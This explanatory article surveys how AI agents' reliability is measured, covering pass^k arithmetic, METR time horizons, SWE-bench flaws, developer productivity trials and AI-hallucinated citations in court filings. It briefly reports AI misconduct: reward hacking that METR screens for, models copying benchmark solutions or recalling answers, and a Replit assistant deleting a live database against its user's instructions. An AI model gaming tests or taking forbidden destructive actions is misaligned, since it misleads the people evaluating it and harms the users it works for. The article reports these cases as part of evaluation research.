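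Both formulas describe a single task. An agent that averages 70% on a benchmark with many tasks might have a 70% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, retrying makes no difference, so pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. Testers can't distinguish the two cases by running each task once. They have to repeat each task, calculate pass^k for each one, and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives the right answer only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

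The second agent is more useful to anyone who knows which tasks it can do, because they can avoid giving it the others. It has no advantage for a customer who doesn't know this, because both agents have the same 34% chance of handling three different requests drawn at random from the whole pool.

Using a small number of runs also tends to overstate an agent's consistency slightly. El Filali and Bedar estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, by raising the observed success rate to the power k, so seven successes in ten runs give 34% for k = 3. This method comes out too high on average. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of three runs from those ten that contain no failure, which is 35 out of 120, or 29%.

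### How METR measures a time horizon

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit research institute, measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, by this measure, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where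 METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

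P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. They measure how difficult the work is rather than how long the AI spends on it, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (63/870)ᵇ equals 1/4, which makes b about 0.53. Tasks therefore have to get about 14 times shorter for the model's odds to improve from even to 4 to 1. Extending the same curve gives 90% success on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes, 95% on tasks of a little over three minutes, and 99% on tasks of about nine seconds. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on March 3, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic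 and are not its final estimate for the model.

The nine-second estimate is too sensitive to the 80% horizon to be taken literally. Doubling the 80% horizon to two hours, with the 50% horizon unchanged, would raise the 99% horizon to 73 seconds, more than eight times as long.

METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also matter far more, because a model that should succeed 99% of the time can't do so if 2% of the tasks are impossible. Even with perfect tasks, being 95% confident that a success rate is at least 99% would require 299 successes in a row on independent tasks, more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole suite.

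A 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent is consistent, either. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last group, its pass@3 would be about 63% and its pass^3 about 38%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would get 88% and 13%. GPT-5 is therefore much more consistent than such an agent, and most of the uncertainty is about which tasks it can do.

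### How precise the horizons are

The confidence intervals are wide, mainly because METR has few long tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Its new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. On the old suite, the upper end had been 1,268 minutes, or 21 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged suite.

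The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The change of task suite lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. It also shortened the measured doubling time of horizons among models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The software around the model had a smaller but sometimes noticeable effect. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's own infrastructure and 78 minutes with its replacement.

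Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly does rise this way, but it barely increases between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also undermines the 90% and 95% horizons in the Opus example, since both fall in that two-to-30-minute range.

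*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much it matters that METR treats its human times as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter if many people gave up on it. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore reasonable to trust METR's trend more than any single horizon. The trend could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

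### METR's November 2026 update

By autumn, the best models were close to the ceiling of the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At the seven-month doubling time METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, they would grow a little over threefold a year.

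The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up this year. With the 228-task suite, METR had already found a doubling time of 89 days, or about three months, among models released since 2024. The estimate depends on which tasks and years are included. But all of METR's recent estimates are well below the original seven months, so one choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the faster growth.

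Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

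The split may come from how companies train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check those results automatically. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because it might take months to prove its worth. METR's longest horizons come from the kind of task on which this training works best, so an engineer can infer little from a 27-hour horizon in coding about a 27-hour job that mostly requires judgment. But the weakness is not fixed, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, but how bad that is also depends on how often human proposals would meet the same standard.

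Ordinary software work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. In METR's follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when their output was graded as a whole and not just by automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does at work. At 80% success, the METR-style time horizons in Naam's comparison are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured in METR's tests, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. METR's own caveats would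 lead you to expect a gap in this direction.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides more direct evidence of the same problem. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

### Twelve measures of reliability

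METR runs each task several times but condenses the results into one curve. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, look at what happens between the runs. They borrow their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which an average success rate would never be enough to certify a machine. An average can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a deleted database. (In 2025, an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to.)

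Their study first circulated in February 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or its current rivals. The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative who changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran every task five times and did further tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that had a 20% chance of failing.

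| Dimension | What the metrics measure | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | Low consistency of outcomes in all models; similar actions from run to run, but in a different order |
| Robustness (three) | How much success falls with broken tools, changed formats or reworded requests | Little harm from broken tools or changed formats; large differences between models on rewording |
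| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Confidence closer to the true success rate in recent models; no clear gain on GAIA in picking out likely failures |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

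The metric for consistent outcomes gives different scores to the two 70% agents described at the start of this section. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take p, the share of runs that succeeded, and calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. They then average over the tasks. The agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. The agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16 over a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, it would average about 0.33, because a small number of runs often makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

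An agent that fails every task every time also scores a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but it can mislead when read on its own.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide the worst cases. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

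The twelve metrics come from only two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and another harness might have produced a different pattern. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. With 26 tasks left, each task is worth about four percentage points.

The errors had also distorted the models' results. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Without the bad tasks, accuracy rose considerably and the agents' confidence matched their results better. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty answer keys don't explain why the models behave differently from one run to the next.

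### Whether reliability comes with capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, which is their main answer to the objection that a capable enough agent needs no separate reliability score. They also describe all four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability, which is too strong for at least one of their metrics. An agent that almost never fails has to be consistent in whether it succeeds. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

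This doesn't extend to everything an engineer cares about. An agent with a 99% success rate could still take very different amounts of time and money from run to run, or do great damage in the remaining 1%. Rabanser and colleagues did find that the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, although this may be because the companies trained for both capability and safety.

METR is fairly optimistic about reliability. Its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Progress could still be slow. If the Opus 4.6 curve keeps its steepness and shifts toward longer tasks as models improve, raising success on a 63-minute task from 80% to 99% would take almost nine doublings of the horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than two and a half years.

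By then, the same model would have a 50% horizon of about 6,300 hours, or three years of full-time work. It seems odd that an AI able to finish a three-year project half the time would still fail one in a hundred hour-long tasks. The curve may be inaccurate for easy tasks, or some failures, such as misreading an instruction, may have little to do with task length. Longer horizons alone would not eliminate such failures. The evidence on rewording makes this second explanation plausible, since some models cope well when a tool breaks but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

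How much inconsistency matters depends on who sees the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They think coding assistants spread widely despite their inconsistency because a programmer can read a bad suggestion and reject it.

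## Code review and randomised trials with working programmers

A programmer who reads a bad suggestion and rejects it has still spent time on it, so a coding assistant can succeed fairly often and still slow its users down. Most coding benchmarks can't detect this because they only check whether the code passes its tests. Programmers also want to know whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, and whether using the tool saves time overall.

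The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets the project's code from before anyone fixed it, along with a description of the problem. Its fix must pass hidden tests that check the new behaviour and check that nothing else broke.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Before a change goes into an open-source project, one of the project's maintainers (the people responsible for it) usually reads the change and can ask for revisions, even if it passes the tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects from the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. Five models had written the changes, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's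 tests.

METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% satisfied a maintainer.

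That adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 reviews. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the gap would disappear only if maintainers rejected about 60% of the fixes their own projects had accepted.

Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change passed the tests but broke something else or did not solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. This was real progress, since a programmer can often fix a style problem in minutes, but the acceptance rate barely reflected it.

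METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, though METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to widen by about ten points a year, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to four points with a standard error of 12. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

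### Tests that reject working code

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a programmer who solves the problem and names the function something else fails. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

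The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, but it does not show how many flaws the other 362 contain.

METR had looked for the same error and found little of it. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. The two results are compatible because a test that can reject a correct fix doesn't always do so, and maintainers also turn down some working code.

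Flawed tests should make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. With suitable prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the human fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

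OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so many of the flaws do not stop models from passing. Some tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes through. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A score of 80% could therefore overstate or understate how often a model writes working code.

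### METR's 2025 trial

Whether an AI tool saves programmers time depends on how long they would have taken without it, which even a perfect test suite would not show. A randomised trial can estimate this by randomly deciding who uses the tool or when. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

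Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and misjudged only the effect of AI. One likely reason is that a programmer does each task once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

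At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified without help, so the slowdown surprised METR too. Some simple arithmetic makes it less strange. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its code takes c minutes. If the code is usable with probability p, and the programmer otherwise starts again by hand, the average time with AI is

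c + (1 − p)T

An AI saves time on average only if the chance that its code is usable is greater than the overhead of using it divided by the time the task takes by hand. For an hour-long task with 20 minutes of overhead, the code has to be usable more than a third of the time. At 58%, the rate at which models passed the tests in METR's review study, the task would take about 45 minutes on average. At 33%, the adjusted rate at which maintainers accepted the models' code, it would take about an hour, the same as without AI. This is only a sketch, since it assumes programmers start over when the code is unusable and they can often salvage part of it, but it shows how a model can score well on tests and still slow programmers down.

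It also suggests why experts on a project might gain least. They do the work faster by hand, which lowers T, but they may have to check the AI's code just as carefully. Becker and colleagues found larger slowdowns on tasks the developers knew better. Screen recordings showed less time spent writing code and more spent prompting, waiting and reviewing. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

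Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the explanation offered by many critics, who blamed inexperience because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The small sample is a better reason for caution, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% and the true slowdown could have been trivial. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a great deal.

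Earlier trials had found that AI helped developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments at three companies, in which 4,867 developers worked with or without an assistant that suggested code completions. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR studied people who knew their code extremely well. The studies also measured different outcomes. Developers can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, whereas METR's developers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

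### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
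| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

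Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, its true effect is a 25% saving. But if the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, even a perfectly randomised trial of the remaining six will find a saving of about 8%. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates, but it couldn't say how much larger. Some developers' times were also unreliable because they worked on other things while an agent was running.

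People have misread these results in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, apparently because METR wrote the 18% saving with a minus sign. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the same number as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR was not entirely consistent either. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration", a firmer claim than the February article made, though the report also calls the method unreliable.

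METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot study in which participants had eight hours on November 30 to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the pilot covers only one task, and without a no-AI group it can't measure how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI.

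Fable 5 was no longer Anthropic's latest model when the pilot came out, since Hong had already tested Fable 5.2. Trials nearly always have this problem because researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to finish weeks of work and then analyse the results. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agents can handle tasks four times as long after about seven months. Benchmarks are much quicker to update because testers can run a new model on the old tasks without hiring anyone. The 2025 trial is now poor evidence about how current tools affect programmers' speed. Its finding that experienced people can misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day is more likely to hold up, since programmers have changed less than the models.

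### Personal use against trials

Programmers disagree about how much to trust their own experience. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) recounts how using coding agents changed the mind of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, about them between October 2025 and January 2026. Programmers who rely on personal use can notice within days that a model is better at the work that matters to them. The refusals in METR's follow-up are similar evidence, and stronger than an opinion poll, because those developers gave up paid work to keep using AI.

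Programmers who prefer trials can point out that the developers in the 2025 trial were also confident but turned out to be wrong. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, gives them some support. It found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. Findings based on opinions were largely positive, while objective or statistically tested ones were more often neutral or negative. People may also like a tool for reasons other than speed, such as finding the work less tiring.

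The larger the speed-up a programmer reports, the less the 2025 result undermines it. Someone who feels 20% faster with AI has much weaker grounds for confidence than someone who finishes a 20-hour job in two hours. The developers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Dividing by 1.5 would still leave them twice as fast. This is only a rough adjustment, since the error may well have changed since 2025, but a misjudgment of that size could not make a slowdown look like a threefold speed-up.

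A real speed-up on the tasks people give to AI can still exaggerate its benefit because, as Epoch AI points out, engineers without AI would have built less or built something different rather than produce the same output by hand. Respondents to METR's survey said the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times, well below the increase in speed. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which weakens the survey's findings.

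Counting code can't replace running a trial. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa still concludes that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, doubts that anyone can measure development speed objectively, because features and bugs vary in size and teams' estimates are notoriously bad.

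*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Both camps may therefore be right, since a programmer at such a firm could correctly report writing code much faster while a manager could correctly report that the firm was releasing little more software. The firms did not adopt AI at random, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's, but it covers far more people and includes colleagues' reviewing work.

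Time saved on one task can also be lost on the next. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents helped people get an initial task right but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. The agents did not help them extend the code correctly afterwards, yet people preferred working with them. Borg (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in which newcomers took over code that others had written with or without AI. The two kinds of code did not differ significantly in how easily the newcomers could develop them further. Borg tested tools that predate the current agents, but the results of the two experiments suggest that AI may harm the programmer's own understanding rather than the code that colleagues inherit.

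## Citation checks and court records in law

Unlike a programmer, who can try out AI-written code and discard it, a lawyer vouches for an AI-written brief by filing it. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, drafted a rule that would have required filers to certify that a human had checked any AI-written text, but later dropped it. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recounts that many commenters thought the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information.

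Lawyers care so much about sources because a statement of law describes what courts or legislatures have decided. If a lawyer writes that judges must find bad faith before they punish someone, and no court or legislature has decided that, the statement is wrong however sensible it sounds. In mathematics, a theorem is still true if someone credits it to the wrong paper.

A citation can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check.

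| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT made up | Look up the name and the volume and page number |
| The case exists but does not say that | A brief that cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing sanctions, although the court had affirmed them | Read the decision |
| The case is no longer good law | A brief that relies on *Chevron* (1984) for deference to government agencies, although the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
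| The quotation is false | A sentence about due process credited to *In re Deepwater Horizon* | Search the text of the decision |

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how the checks work on a single citation. A man who had pleaded guilty in a drug case was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for leading others. His lawyer had drafted the brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The brief cited *United States v. Washington* as a case in which the Sixth Circuit had reversed such increases on similar facts, and attributed a supporting quotation to page 985 of the law report. *Washington* is a real decision from 2013, so the citation passes the first check. But the quotation isn't there, and the judges could not find similar language in any other legal authority. The court in *Washington* had also upheld the increase, which made the case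 more useful to the prosecution than to the defendant, so there was no need to check whether it was still good law.

Software that checked only whether cases exist would have passed every citation the judges objected to. The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The lawyer had never been disciplined in a 40-year career, and he admitted the errors promptly. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and referred him for possible discipline. The judges had no reason to ask how many good briefs he had produced with the same tool, though an engineer might want to know.

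### From *Mata* to the hallucination database

The first widely reported case of this kind was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a suit against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases. The volume and page number given for one of them, *Varghese*, led to a different case, and a real judge had supposedly helped decide *Varghese*. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

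By *Fletcher*, in February 2026, the errors had become harder to spot. Elrod's court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact in one reply brief, nearly all attached to real cases or documents. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and mentioned AI only when the judges asked directly. The court fined her $2,500. Elrod writes that the false material AI models generate, known as hallucinations, now often consists of false quotations or misstated law rather than fake cases. Fake citations still appear, however. *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, a Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog post, reports that the court found more than 24 of them in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, also from 2026, along with missing quotations and real cases that did not support the argument.

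Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public record of these cases. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 2,334 in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases come from the United States, where court documents are easier to get. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

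Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about a fifth. The median sum in lawyers' cases that involved money was $3,000, although one pair of orders totalled more than $110,000.

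The database shows that *Mata* was not an isolated case. CoCounsel and several of its competitors appear in the entries, so buying a product made for lawyers is not complete protection.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, which would be the denominator for an error rate, and it is unclear what share of the errors courts notice and write about.

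The failure rate depends on how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed and what share of the bad ones courts caught, and both numbers are unknown. Vaquill found 361 American cases involving lawyers in 2026, up to October 12. If lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted briefs in that time and courts had caught every bad one, the failure rate would be 0.036%. If they had filed 100,000 and courts had caught one bad brief in ten, it would be 3.6%, a hundred times as high. The reporting bias is the reverse of the one in mathematics, where companies announce the proofs that worked. In law, failures are on the public record, and the database omits briefs with no mistakes.

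The count can also grow without the tools getting worse. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but Charlotin began collecting cases in the spring of 2025, so part of the increase may reflect the start of his search. Use of AI was also growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

For the same reason, the database can't show which tool is safest. ChatGPT is named most often, in about 57 of the American lawyers' cases, compared with 14 for Claude and five for Gemini. Without knowing how many lawyers use each tool, we can't tell whether ChatGPT makes more mistakes or just has more users. In about four-fifths of the cases, the database doesn't identify the tool.

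In February, Elrod cited Charlotin's figures as evidence that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin now thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly counts have fallen since Elrod wrote, which fits Charlotin's view. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth.

Some of that decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Between October 10 and November 23, the database grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 it had for the whole fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were older decisions. But if the fall from 462 to 376 remains, it is better evidence of improvement than the earlier rise was of worsening, because lawyers were probably using AI more. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. The change Elrod described could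 also have contributed, since a misstated holding is much easier to miss than a case that doesn't exist.

In science, researchers can count sound citations as well as bad ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. That is 0.13% of all the references checked, and the share for 2025 must be higher because only some of those references came from that year. Neither share is a model's error rate, because both include references that people found and typed themselves. Measuring how often a tool fails requires giving it a fixed set of questions and grading every answer.

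### Error rates of legal research tools

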